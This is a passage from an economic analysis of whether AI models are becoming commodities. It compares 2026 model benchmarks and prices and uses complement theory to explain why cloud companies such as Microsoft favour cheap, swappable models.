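Most critics of these claims first point out that the executives making them stand to benefit. The Decoder says Nadella is arguing in his own interest, since Microsoft's models lag behind the competition and it wants to keep businesses on Azure. MBI Deep Dives' *Nadella's truth*, an investor's commentary on the November interview, says his view fits Microsoft's position very well, and that Amazon, which has no leading model either, holds a similar view. Ellison also has a commercial interest, since he sells the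 databases that hold the private data he calls so valuable.

The same critics often think Nadella is at least partly right. MBI Deep Dives finds his version of the future "highly credible." Ojha, in *Satya's Convenient Truth*, jokes that "of course Microsoft believes in ecosystems," then says Nadella is "probably right." Unhyped AI's *Satya Nadella Has Seen That the Frontier Model Story Is Becoming Untenable* calls his focus on what organizations learn a necessary correction to "model worship." A motive is a good reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. The labs have motives too. Nadella said in November that an independent lab trying to raise money has to "put some numbers out there."

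The executives also have conflicting interests. Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI after October 2025, a stake then worth about $135 billion, according to Javaid Sofi in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. Much of that value could disappear if models became true commodities, so Nadella has some reason to hope that he's wrong about them.

Oracle has even more to lose, because it is building enormous data centers for OpenAI. On the December call, an analyst asked what Oracle would have to do if one of its larger customers could not pay. Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's chief executives, said Oracle could transfer computers to another customer within hours and that new customers typically put them to use in two or three days. His answer suggests that the engineering is manageable, but Oracle might still struggle to find new customers, since a collapse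 in model profits could hurt several labs at once, and those labs are the customers most likely to want the computers.

### Swapping the model but not the cloud

Sofi accepts Nadella's advice but considers it incomplete. A company that can change models easily is safer from any one lab's price increases. But its data, tests and agents have to be stored and run somewhere, and building them with one cloud's storage and tools makes that cloud harder to leave. Making models cheap and replaceable would then shift value to the companies that own the underlying computing infrastructure, including Microsoft. Sofi points to a two-year investigation in which Britain's competition regulator found that technical barriers, fees for taking data out, and software licensing all lock customers into their existing clouds.

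Sofi also reverses Nadella's comparison with globalization. A World Intellectual Property Organization study found that Chinese labor received about 1 percent of the price of an iPhone 7, while Apple kept 42 percent. The factories were essential, but Apple owned the design, the brand and the customer relationship. Sofi argues that if models become interchangeable, they will be in the factories' position, and the cloud will be like a port that all goods must pass through.

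Some details of Microsoft's plan support his worry. Nadella told Stratechery that a company's AI capability should include "some set of weights," and he confirmed that the deepest customization was possible only with Microsoft's own models. The insurer could take its corrections and tests to a different model, but not the weights it had spent months tuning, so it would have to train again. But Nadella said customers could tune an open-weight model elsewhere and bring it into Copilot, which would reduce this dependence.

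Swapping models can also be harder in practice than executives make it sound. Nadella told Thompson that customers would be able to use any developer's model in Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft product for delegating office work to an agent. Thompson later found that Microsoft's documentation still described the product as using Anthropic's models. Changing clouds also seems to take a lot of paid labor, since Copie's consulting firm has built a new line of business moving customers' AI work onto AWS.

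Sofi would also apply Nadella's test to the cloud, asking whether a company can move the whole system around its model elsewhere. He advises companies to keep data and tests in portable formats and, where practical, to use a second cloud. But he doubts that customers can do this alone, since they don't set the costs of leaving. The European Union's Data Act will remove one of those costs in January 2027 by barring cloud providers from charging customers to take their data out.

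## Does the market treat AI models as commodities?

If AI models are becoming commodities, as several cloud executives say, rival models should do about equally good work and be priced close to what they cost to run. Customers should be able to switch between them easily. Market shares should also be unstable, because a developer can't hold on to customers who see no difference between its model and a rival's.

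A product can pass some of these tests and fail others. Few people could tell bottled waters apart in a blind tasting, but some brands cost several times as much as others. Price is the most important of the four tests because it shows how much more buyers will pay for one model than for another.

### How far apart are the models?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared open-weight and private models on December 3, 2026, using scores from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models. The best private model on sale to the public, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

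These gaps grow until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. The figures may also understate the labs' lead, since labs can have stronger unreleased models.

The gap was much wider in 2023. SemiAnalysis compared models of that period on four tests, with the best result set at 100. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.7 and Meta's open-weight Llama 2 averaged 39.9. Since 2024 the gap has risen and fallen but not closed. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 at 71 days behind when it was released, DeepSeek's R1 at 130 and Kimi K3 at 95. The research group Epoch AI, which uses its own index, finds an average gap of four months since January 2026, up from three in an earlier estimate. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on that date,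 which turned out to be the day of Raschka's comparison.

An average score also hides large differences between tasks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of the launch, compares Kimi with leading private models. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding and command-line work, Kimi scored 65.7 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4. But on ProgramBench, which tests rebuilding whole programs, Kimi scored 31.5 against 65.0 for a private model. A company might therefore find Kimi interchangeable with a private model for the kind of work in Terminal-Bench, but not for rebuilding whole programs.

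The gap is also wider in computer security, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, as the best open-weight model. Some of that gap may be deliberate. Moonshot removed security material from Kimi's training data before publishing the weights, which lowered the model's score on Moonshot's own hacking test from 90.5 to 81.0 percent.

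Private models also have an advantage on longer tasks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that both open and private models are adequate for tasks under about eight hours. At first, only private models could manage tasks of 8 to 12 hours, but open models could do so about four months later.

The leading private models also differ from each other. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares the model of that name with GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. On FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent, GPT-6 Astra 42.8 and Gemini 41.1. Gemini did best on a test of business workflows. The gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra was wider on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra 20.8.

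Anthropic chose the tests, and its comparison doesn't include OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra. But Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released about two months before Fable 5.2, scored 17.9 percent on the freelance projects, so even a large lead in this market can be brief.

### The price of last year's ability and the price of the best

A buyer who needs a fixed level of ability pays much less every year. According to a Stanford report cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, the price of a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, a drop of more than 280-fold.

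Prices for cheaper models fell quickly again in the summer of 2026. On July 30, three weeks after launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest version, Luna, by about 80 percent and its mid-range version, Terra, by 20 percent, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). It left the price of Sol, the most powerful version, unchanged. Google had introduced two cheaper models shortly before. Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* describes the cuts as a response to Chinese models such as Kimi K3. In late August, OpenAI cut Sol's price by more than 20 percent in a temporary promotion, and Anthropic also announced price cuts that month.

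The price of the best models, by contrast, rose at both Anthropic and OpenAI during the summer of 2026, while news stories described a race to the bottom. Anthropic listed models at $75 per million output tokens in October 2025. In May 2026 its top listed model, Opus 4.8, cost $25, and by September it had a more capable model, Fable 5.1, at $50. OpenAI's most expensive mainstream model cost $30 in June and $50 in September, when GPT-6 Astra came out. Both labs cut their top price to $40 in November with their next models.

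The table shows standard list prices in early December 2026, in dollars per million tokens.

| Model | Developer | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 8.00 | 40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 8.00 | 40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.00 | 20.00 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon | Google | 4.00 | 20.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | Moonshot | 2.00 | 10.00 |
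| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Anthropic and OpenAI charge exactly the same for their best models. This is only weak evidence that models are commodities, because sellers of a commodity have to match the market price, but two companies that watch each other closely and want to avoid a price war might also charge the same. Google Cloud charges half as much as the other two, even after Google's prices doubled on December 1, when a promotion ended. OpenAI's prices differ 80-fold from Luna to Astra, which would make no sense if its customers thought the models were equally good.

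Open-weight models also sell at very different prices. Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026) put the combined price of a million input and a million output tokens at $12 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 75 cents for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at quiet times of day. DeepSeek charges twice as much at busy times, as some electricity companies do. One would expect higher prices at busy times if customers are paying mostly for machine time.

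Customers can switch to cheaper models, so list prices don't show what they pay. Ramp, a corporate spending company, tracks what American businesses pay per million tokens across all the models they use. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that this average fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in early September. Both figures are far below the list prices of leading models, probably in part because developers give steep discounts for text that a customer sends repeatedly. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges 40 cents for such text instead of $8.

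Ara Kharazian, Ramp's chief economist, attributed the drop partly to price cuts and partly to customers choosing simpler models. The share of use going to frontier models fell from 53 percent in early August to 45 percent by September. Kharazian said tokens were starting to trade more like a commodity, but in his data businesses paid an average of 90 cents per million tokens to Anthropic and 48 cents to OpenAI. He inferred that Anthropic "probably has some pricing power," though he thought it was weakening. Some of the difference may come from customers using Anthropic for harder work that requires more expensive models.

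### Hosts of the same model

The strongest evidence of commodity-like competition comes from companies that host the same open-weight model. In October, *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 26 providers for Kimi K3, with input prices starting at 65 cents per million tokens. Moonshot's price was about $3, judging by the one-third discount it gave K3's successor. Hosts undercut Moonshot less on output, for which several charged $13 to $15, compared with Moonshot's $15.

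Even these hosts don't sell quite the same thing. One of the cheapest produced 150 tokens a second, while another produced only 7 and took almost a minute to start. Some run a compressed version of the model, which saves memory but can make the answers worse. A buyer who wants speed or reliability may therefore pay more for the same weights.

Hosts of private models don't compete this way on their public prices. *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists the same $8 and $40 at OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft. Customers who insist on processing in the United States pay 10 percent more, and that surcharge is also the same at Amazon and Microsoft. A customer might still get a discount through a private contract.

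### What a finished task costs

Why would anyone pay $40 for output from one model when another with nearly the same average score costs $10? One reason is that customers want finished work, and a cheap attempt that fails can be expensive. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) proposes comparing models by the cost of a completed task:

cost per completed task = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) × expected number of attempts

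Suppose a company wants an AI agent to fix a software bug, and each attempt uses 100,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens. An attempt costs 40 cents at Kimi K3.1 Pro's prices and $1.60 at Fable 5.2's. Suppose also, with rates invented for this example, that Kimi succeeds 60 percent of the time and Fable 90 percent. If a model's chance of success is the same on every attempt, the expected number of attempts is 1 divided by that chance, or about 1.67 for Kimi and 1.11 for Fable. A fixed bug then costs an average of 67 cents with Kimi and $1.78 with Fable.

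Kimi, the cheaper model, costs much less per successful attempt. The private model costs four times as much per attempt, so it would have to succeed more than four times as often to be cheaper per success. On ProgramBench, where Kimi did badly, the private model succeeded only about twice as often.

But someone has to check whether each attempt worked. If an engineer does it, the cost of their time has to be added to every attempt, including the failures.

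| Cost of checking one attempt | Cheap model, per fixed bug | Expensive model, per fixed bug |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.67 | $1.78 |
| $2 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| $10 | $17.33 | $12.89 |

The two models cost the same when a check costs $2, which is two minutes of work for an engineer paid $60 an hour. If checking takes longer, the expensive model is cheaper overall. A cheap model may also use more tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* found that Kimi produced 150 million output tokens on the firm's tests, against a median of 87 million for comparable models. If Kimi's output exceeded Fable's by the same ratio here, the break-even cost of a check would fall to about $1.57.

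The formula also assumes that trying again helps. A model that doesn't understand a problem may fail every time, in which case the expected number of attempts is infinite. Trying a different model doesn't always help either. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) studies how shared failures limit systems that combine models, covering 67 models from 21 families. If every available model gets a question wrong, software that chooses among them can't get it right.

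Whether buyers treat models as interchangeable depends on how hard the work is and also on how easily they can check it. An automatic test can check a date a model copied from a form, so the buyer can use the cheapest model and rerun the failures. But a lawyer has to read a long contract in full to find out whether the model missed a clause, and a missed clause could cost far more than any model.

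OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in September that she would like to charge business customers for completed work instead of tokens. OpenAI would then pay for failed attempts, and its prices would be harder to compare with those of a competitor that charges by the token.

### Is Anthropic selling near cost?

This test uses marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. For a trained model, this is mainly the cost of the machine time and electricity needed to answer another request. It excludes the cost of training because the developer has already paid it.

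Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million on third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion seems at first to show a company with little room to cut prices. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company's expenses included $2 billion in non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Without those charges and stock-based pay, its operating margin was 15 percent, down from 19 percent in the second quarter. (Its much larger net loss, $23.3 billion, came mostly from an accounting charge on convertible notes and has little to do with the price of tokens.)

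Even the 15 percent margin is what remains after Anthropic has paid for research on future models, so it is a poor measure of the margin on answering a request. A gross margin, which subtracts only the direct cost of what a company sells, would be more useful. Kahn put the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion for the first half of 2026, or around 15 percent of the roughly $16.3 billion in revenue. If the cloud marketplaces also kept 16 cents of each dollar they brought in, as they did in 2025, their fees took about another 8 percent of total revenue. By this rough estimate, Anthropic would have kept a little under 80 cents of each dollar before paying for research, staff and other expenses. The true gross margin could well be lower, since the $2.4 billion may leave out costs such as customer support.

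In November 2025 Dylan Patel estimated that Anthropic's margin on inference had risen from below 40 percent to above 60 percent. His estimate and the rough figure for 2026 don't measure exactly the same thing, but neither looks typical of a commodity business.

Price cuts reduced Anthropic's revenue only slightly relative to its growth. New model versions and contractual discounts lowered third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, or roughly 3.5 percent of the quarter's total, but revenue still grew by $5.4 billion from the second quarter.

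Falling prices alone don't show that margins are shrinking, because the cost of running models is falling too. OpenAI attributed its July price cuts to making its models more efficient. If a model becomes 80 percent cheaper to run and its developer cuts the price by 80 percent, the developer keeps the same percentage margin but makes less money per token.

To keep earning a high margin on each request, a lab also has to keep paying to train new models. If Anthropic stopped, an open-weight model could match its best one in about three months, based on Raschka's figures. Customers would then have much less reason to pay extra for Anthropic's model.

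### Do customers switch?

The technical work of setting up a new model can take minutes. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the programmer Willison (2026) describes trying the model when it came out, using a command that works with any service that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. Willison mainly had to supply Moonshot's address and the model's name.

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) looks for evidence of switching in data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one account. The study uses OpenRouter's public rankings, which provide 16,584 daily observations of 249 models, and weekly figures on which apps used which models. Many apps used several models at once. Some new models took customers mainly from existing ones, while others mostly brought in new use. If models were true commodities, a new one would attract customers only by being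 cheaper, and an app would have little reason to use several except as backups.

*State of AI* (2026) analyzed 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic and found that models priced 10 percent lower were used only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more. It concludes that proprietary models keep their pricing power for important work.

That conclusion may be right, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. Expensive models are usually better, so the comparison can't separate the effect of price from the effect of quality. A better test would follow a single model before and after a price cut while its competitors' prices stayed the same. A commodity seller who charged even slightly more than the market price would lose nearly all its customers, and the study can't show how many Anthropic would lose if it did the same.

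Later data from the same marketplace suggest much more movement. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that private models handled about 80 percent of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025, even though they cost about six times as much as open models, which reached about 90 percent of their performance. (The average prices in the paper, $1.86 and 23 cents, differ by a factor of eight.) By July 2026, private models from the four leading American labs handled only 23 percent. Part of the drop may come from the later figure leaving out private models from other companies. Total use of the four labs' models on OpenRouter was still growing, but use of open models and other developers' models was growing much faster.

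By contrast, only 3.6 percent of Ramp's customers used open-source or Chinese models in September. Ramp counts businesses and OpenRouter counts tokens, so a few programmers running agents all day could greatly change OpenRouter's figures without affecting Ramp's. OpenRouter's users have also chosen a service that makes switching easy, while a typical company on Ramp may have a contract with one lab and staff who are used to its products. Ramp may also miss some open models that companies buy through a cloud account. Neither group represents the whole market, but the difference between them suggests that buyers often stay with a lab for reasons other than the model itself.

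One such reason is memory. A chatbot or agent that has worked with someone for months has a record of their projects and preferences, which is hard to move to another company's product. Companies can keep this record if they switch to another model from the same lab. Kharazian says many are saving money this way by making cheaper models, such as OpenAI's Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet, the default for their employees.

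### Unstable shares can mean two things

Companies' positions in this market change quickly. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, about 13 times as much as a year earlier, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). OpenAI's business revenue grew by 32 percent between June and July, and Kharazian thought it was winning a larger share of tokens by charging less. Moonshot's annualized sales rose from $300 million in June to more than $1 billion in August, Huxiu reports, citing Bloomberg.

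Market shares can shift because buyers don't care whose product they get, as in a commodity market, or because they care a great deal and keep moving to the best product. Anthropic charged nearly twice as much per token as OpenAI throughout the year up to September and still grew enormously, which fits the second explanation better. OpenAI's recent gains fit the first. Market shares alone can't show whether buyers treat models as commodities, and they are probably the least useful of the four tests.

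### Routine work and frontier work

The tests give different answers because the term "AI models" covers at least two markets. In July 2026, PitchBook sorted models by output price and found most clustered at the low and high ends, which it called a "commodity floor" and a "reliability premium."

Justin Copie's view that models are mostly "smart enough" holds up best for the least demanding work, such as summarizing claims, sorting email and copying data from forms. Software or a quick human check can catch many of the mistakes, and the price of using models for this work has been falling for years. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain share in this kind of repetitive automation.

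AI models are least like commodities in long programming projects and original research. Leading models differ clearly on this work, their mistakes are expensive to find, and Anthropic and OpenAI can charge $40 where Moonshot charges $10. Their November price cuts suggest that competition still limits what they can charge, but these prices remain far above the cost of running a model.

Work also moves from one market to the other. If only the best private model can do a task today, an open-weight model will often be able to do it in three to six months, and the price of the task will then fall. Interconnects describes open models as in perpetual catch-up, because the best private models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. The labs' income therefore depends on whether customers find new uses for the best models as fast as the old uses become cheap.

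Relatively few customers will decide whether the market treats AI models as commodities. Among businesses that use Ramp, an expense-management platform, the top 1 percent of spenders account for about 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. Those top spenders cut their AI spending per employee by nearly 10 percent in August. One month is too short to show a trend, and Anthropic's total revenue still grew by 47 percent that quarter.

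## Why would a cloud company want models to be cheap?

Cloud companies sell the computing that models run on, so they can gain when models get cheaper, even though they take a cut of model sales. When a model's price falls, customers have more left to spend on computing, and some who couldn't afford both now can. Economists call products that people use together complements, and a company usually gains when a complement of its product gets cheaper.

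Joel Spolsky, a former Microsoft product manager, turned this into business advice in *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002): "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." If flights to Miami become cheaper, more people need hotel rooms there, and the hotels can charge more. A company should therefore want its products' complements to be as cheap as possible.

Microsoft is his best-known example. It licensed its operating system to IBM for the first PCs but kept the right to sell it to everyone else. Hundreds of manufacturers then copied IBM's design and drove down the price of PCs. More people bought PCs, and they all needed an operating system. Sofi thinks Nadella's call for swappable models would have a similar effect, making models cheaper and increasing demand for Azure.

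*Laws of Tech*, a survey of such cases by the essayist Gwern Branwen, includes Stability AI, which got the strategy backwards by making its own product a commodity. The company paid to develop Stable Diffusion, a family of image-generating models, and published the weights. It hoped to earn money by hosting and customizing the models, but few customers wanted those services from it. Companies that rented out cheap GPUs were among those that benefited.

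### Copper, zinc and brass

The theory behind Spolsky's advice dates from 1838, when the French mathematician Augustin Cournot imagined that one company controlled all the copper and another all the zinc, and that both metals were useful only for making brass. He proved that brass would cost more than if one company owned both metals (in English in Cournot, 2008).

*Introduction to Chapters VII and IX of Augustin Cournot* (Salinger, 2008) explains why with an example of two monopolists, one selling peanut butter and the other jelly. Each sells 2 million jars a year at $4, and each jar costs $2 to make, so each company earns $4 million. If both cut their price to $3.60, they would sell 2.6 million jars each and earn $4.16 million. But if the jelly company alone cut its price enough to raise sales by the same amount, it would earn only $3.12 million and the peanut butter company would get most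 of the benefit, so neither company cuts its price.

The same reasoning works for a lab and a cloud. Suppose that one lab sells the only model, one cloud sells the only computers that can run it, and neither has any costs. Customers would take 100 units if the combination were free, and they buy one unit fewer for every dollar on the combined price:

Q = 100 − (m + c)

Here m is the price of the model, c is the price of the cloud, and Q is the number of units sold. If the cloud company raises its price by a dollar, it gains about a dollar on each of the Q units it sells but loses one sale, worth about c dollars. It should therefore raise its price until c equals Q, and the lab should do the same with m. When both prices equal Q, the equation becomes Q = 100 − 2Q, so each company charges 33.3 and earns about 1,111.

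Now suppose the model is free. The cloud still sets c equal to Q, but Q is now 100 − c, so the cloud charges 50 and earns 2,500. Its price and its unit sales both rise by 50 percent, and customers still pay less in total.

| | Model price | Cloud price | Customer pays | Lab earns | Cloud earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lab, one cloud | 33.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 1,111 | 1,111 |
| Free model | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 2,500 |
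| Computing at cost | 50 | 0 | 50 | 2,500 | 0 |

In this example, the cloud would pay up to 1,389 to have someone develop an equally good model and give it away.

Cournot also showed that the total price rises with the number of separate monopolists. If four monopolists each sold one of chips, computing, models and applications, customers would pay 80 in total and each seller would earn only 400. A cloud company therefore has reason to want cheap chips as well as cheap models, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft all design their own chips.

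Unlike the companies in the example, which only post prices, real clouds and labs negotiate long contracts, and these may avoid some of the overcharging. ProMarket describes research by Alessandro Kadner-Graziano, who finds that Cournot's effect applies only in certain scenarios.

### Labs want cheap clouds

The last row of the table shows the same strategy from the lab's side. If competition among the clouds that run a model pushes the price of computing down to cost, the lab charges 50 and earns the full 2,500. This helps explain why OpenAI and Anthropic both sell through several clouds and rent machines from several suppliers. Branwen compares the ideal position to an arms dealer's, selling to all sides, and adds that three customers are much better than two, because two can still cooperate.

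The labs have simpler reasons too, such as reaching more customers and finding enough computing power. Competition between clouds doesn't show up in what customers pay for private models, since OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft all list GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price. If the labs benefit from this competition, they do so through lower rent and smaller marketplace fees, which the companies mostly keep secret.

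### When is a free model good enough?

The free model in the example is as good as the one it replaces. If it were worse, and customers would take only V units of the combination at a price of zero, the cloud would earn V²/4. It earned 1,111 with the expensive model, so it gains from the free one only if V is above 66.7. By this measure, the free model can be up to a third less attractive before the cloud would prefer the expensive one. An open-weight model is probably good enough by that standard for routine work, but may well not be for long programming projects.

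A large gap in quality between rival models can also change how cloud companies and AI labs share the money. *Competing Complements* (Casadesus-Masanell, Nalebuff and Yoffie, 2007) models Microsoft as the only seller of an operating system, with Intel and AMD selling the chips. Microsoft gained from their rivalry when the chips were close in quality. But when AMD's were much worse, Microsoft could earn less than if Intel were the only chipmaker. Microsoft expected to sell upgrades and other software to each new PC owner, so it kept its price very low to attract them. Intel could then raise its price and take more of the total. Cloud companies similarly hope that AI customers will also buy storage, databases and security. If one lab is far ahead, a cloud company that cuts its prices to win those customers may mostly help the lab.

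The example is also unrealistic because it has only one cloud. An open-weight model helps every company that hosts it, and when many hosts compete, customers get most of the benefit of the free model. A cloud still gains if it also sells something harder to replace, such as the database that holds its customers' records.

A cloud company also gains from cheaper models when computing is scarce. Microsoft has told investors that demand for Azure exceeds its capacity, Sofi reports. Suppose the cloud in the example has only 30 units to sell, and can sell them all at 35 when the model also costs 35. If the model's price falls to 20, the cloud can charge 50 and still sell everything. Customers pay 70 either way, so the cloud keeps the whole saving. A rival that is also sold out has no reason to undercut it.

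Spolsky would probably have doubted that a cloud company could carry out this strategy. He thought software could easily make hardware a commodity, because a small piece of code lets a program run on any machine. But he thought it was "incredibly hard" for hardware to make software a commodity, because even small differences between two programs make people reluctant to switch.

Microsoft is trying to remove those differences. On its July 2026 earnings call, Nadella described a system that keeps an agent's memory, context and tools separate from the model, so that "every model is substitutable," according to CRN's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*. IBM did something similar when it documented how the parts of its PC fit together, which let other companies make competing add-ons. Nadella also said that the number of customers using models from more than one provider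 had grown fivefold since the start of the year.

### Hosting and releasing open models

All four hyperscalers host open-weight models. This fits the theory that cloud companies want models to be cheap, but they could also be hosting whatever customers want to buy. They host the most expensive private models just as readily.

Lobbying for open models is better evidence of a strategy than hosting them, because a cloud company can host models without campaigning for them. On July 24, 2026, a coalition that included cloud firms published a letter arguing that open weights strengthen competition and help customers avoid being locked in, according to *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, updated November 2026). The signatories may believe this, but a cloud company also has a financial reason to agree.

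Paying to develop a model and then giving it away is even stronger evidence that a cloud company wants models to be cheap. Branwen's clearest AI example is CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs and was an early funder of EleutherAI, a group that set out to build an open equivalent of OpenAI's GPT-3. Amazon also fits fairly well, since it has an enormous cloud business and no leading private model to protect, and it released the open-weight model Ergo. Google gives away its small Gemma models but keeps the weights of Gemini private, as expected of a company that makes money from its best model. Its free tools can still support its hardware business. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) cites Widder and colleagues, who point out that Google designed TensorFlow, its free software for building AI systems, to work easily with its own TPU chips.

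Alibaba is both a developer and a cloud company. It publishes the weights of Qwen models and charges customers who run them on its machines. By August 2026, people had published more than 150,000 modified versions of Qwen on Hugging Face.

Developers may also publish weights to benefit from those modified versions. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) argues that a developer gives up immediate revenue in exchange for faster progress, because outsiders improve the technology for free. The paper finds that researchers working on language models became significantly more active after Meta released LLaMA.

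Xu and colleagues give nearly the opposite explanation to Spolsky's. In their analysis, openness makes a developer's model easier for a customer to adapt. The customer learns the model's strengths and weaknesses by working with it, which makes a rival's model harder to adopt by comparison. A developer might therefore open a model to keep customers, whereas a cloud that wants cheap models would like customers to switch freely. But openness also has a drawback for the developer, since customers can reuse some of the published tools with a rival's model. How open the developer should be depends on how much of the customer's experience carries over to the rival's model.

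Under either explanation, a developer may stop publishing weights when it no longer gains from doing so. Meta published Llama's weights through 2025, then introduced Muse Spark in April 2026 without releasing its weights. A cloud company that relies on other developers' open models can't be sure those developers will keep releasing them.

### Microsoft's cheaper models

In June 2026 Microsoft introduced seven models of its own under the name MAI. *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models* (Wheatley, 2026) says that one of them, MAI-Thinking-1, matched the coding ability of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in blind tests. On July 7 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had begun using MAI models for tens of thousands of Excel and Outlook prompts that it previously sent to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. That was a small change, since Copilot handles many millions of prompts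 a week.

Microsoft wanted to save money. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, called Anthropic a very expensive supplier and said Microsoft hoped to reduce and eventually end its spending on Anthropic, according to InternetUA's *Менше витрат на ШІ. Microsoft замінює ChatGPT і Claude власними моделями* (2026). At the time, Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens, while DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro cost 87 cents.

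On July 23 Microsoft AI's *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026) announced that the company's Excel model matched GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks and was cheaper to run. Microsoft did the measuring itself, and a small specialized model has its best chance on common tasks. According to ITPro's *‘We are now seeing MAI models outperform general-purpose frontier models’*, Nadella wrote the same day that software now has "real marginal cost for the first time," and he planned to use the models in Copilot Chat and PowerPoint too.

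One version of the theory comes close to describing this case. In *One-Way Essential Complements*, Chen and Nalebuff (2006) studied a company that sells an essential product, such as Windows, while another company sells an optional extra that works only with it, such as a web browser. They found that the first company can gain by making its own version of the extra and giving it away, as Microsoft did with Internet Explorer, because customers will then pay more for the essential product. When the extra is worth little compared with the essential product, the first company earns as much this way as it would by owning the other company.

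But Excel users don't buy a model and computing power separately. They pay Microsoft for Copilot, and Microsoft supplies the model, so a cheaper model lets Microsoft earn more from Copilot even if it sells no more of it. Ordinary cost-cutting explains the July changes well enough. The changes also fit Microsoft's interest in not depending on a single supplier, and having a usable alternative should help in its next negotiation with Anthropic. Microsoft also sells MAI models to Azure customers through Foundry, which could eventually push down what those customers pay for other models. That would be closer to Spolsky's strategy.

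Chen and Nalebuff also found that the seller of the essential product has no reason to degrade a rival's extra, even if it sells a competing one. That might reassure Anthropic, which has warned investors that cloud providers could favor other models when they allot computing power. But Chen and Nalebuff assume that the essential product costs nothing to supply, whereas a cloud company that is short of chips has to decide whose AI model gets them.

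### Clouds with money on both sides

The worked example treats the cloud and the lab as unrelated companies, but Microsoft, Amazon and Google own parts of labs whose models they sell, and they also collect a share of the sales. Suppose the cloud takes 20 percent of the model's revenue and owns a quarter of the lab. It gets 20 cents of every dollar as a fee and a quarter of the remaining 80 cents through its stake, or 40 cents in all.

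The cloud now charges less for computing, 23.1, because it also earns money on every unit the lab sells. The lab charges 38.5. The cloud's total income, including its share of the lab's revenue, is about 1,479, up from 1,111 but far below the 2,500 it would earn if the model were free. A fee and a stake of this size weaken a cloud's interest in cheap models but do not remove it.

Microsoft also appears to earn far more from Azure than from Copilot. Azure's revenue passed $75 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, while Sofi cites an estimate of $2 billion to $4 billion a year for Copilot. Microsoft also reported a $3.2 billion gain on its investment in Anthropic in July 2026, according to Silicon Canals (2026).

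A bigger problem for the theory is that labs are also among the clouds' biggest customers. Anthropic needs profitable models to pay what it has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft. If model prices fell to the cost of running the models, the clouds might gain many small customers but lose a few enormous ones. Branwen notes that, in general, suppliers with almost no profit can't afford to develop the new technology that the dominant company wants from them. Apple has had to lend money to some of its hardware suppliers for this reason.

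Each cloud company balances these interests differently. Google sells its own leading model, so it has the most to lose from cheap ones. Oracle has no frontier model, but it is building data centers that OpenAI will have to pay for. The theory probably fits routine tasks best, where cheap models bring in customers who otherwise wouldn't use AI, and the labs don't depend on high prices.

### Cheap models, open models and safety

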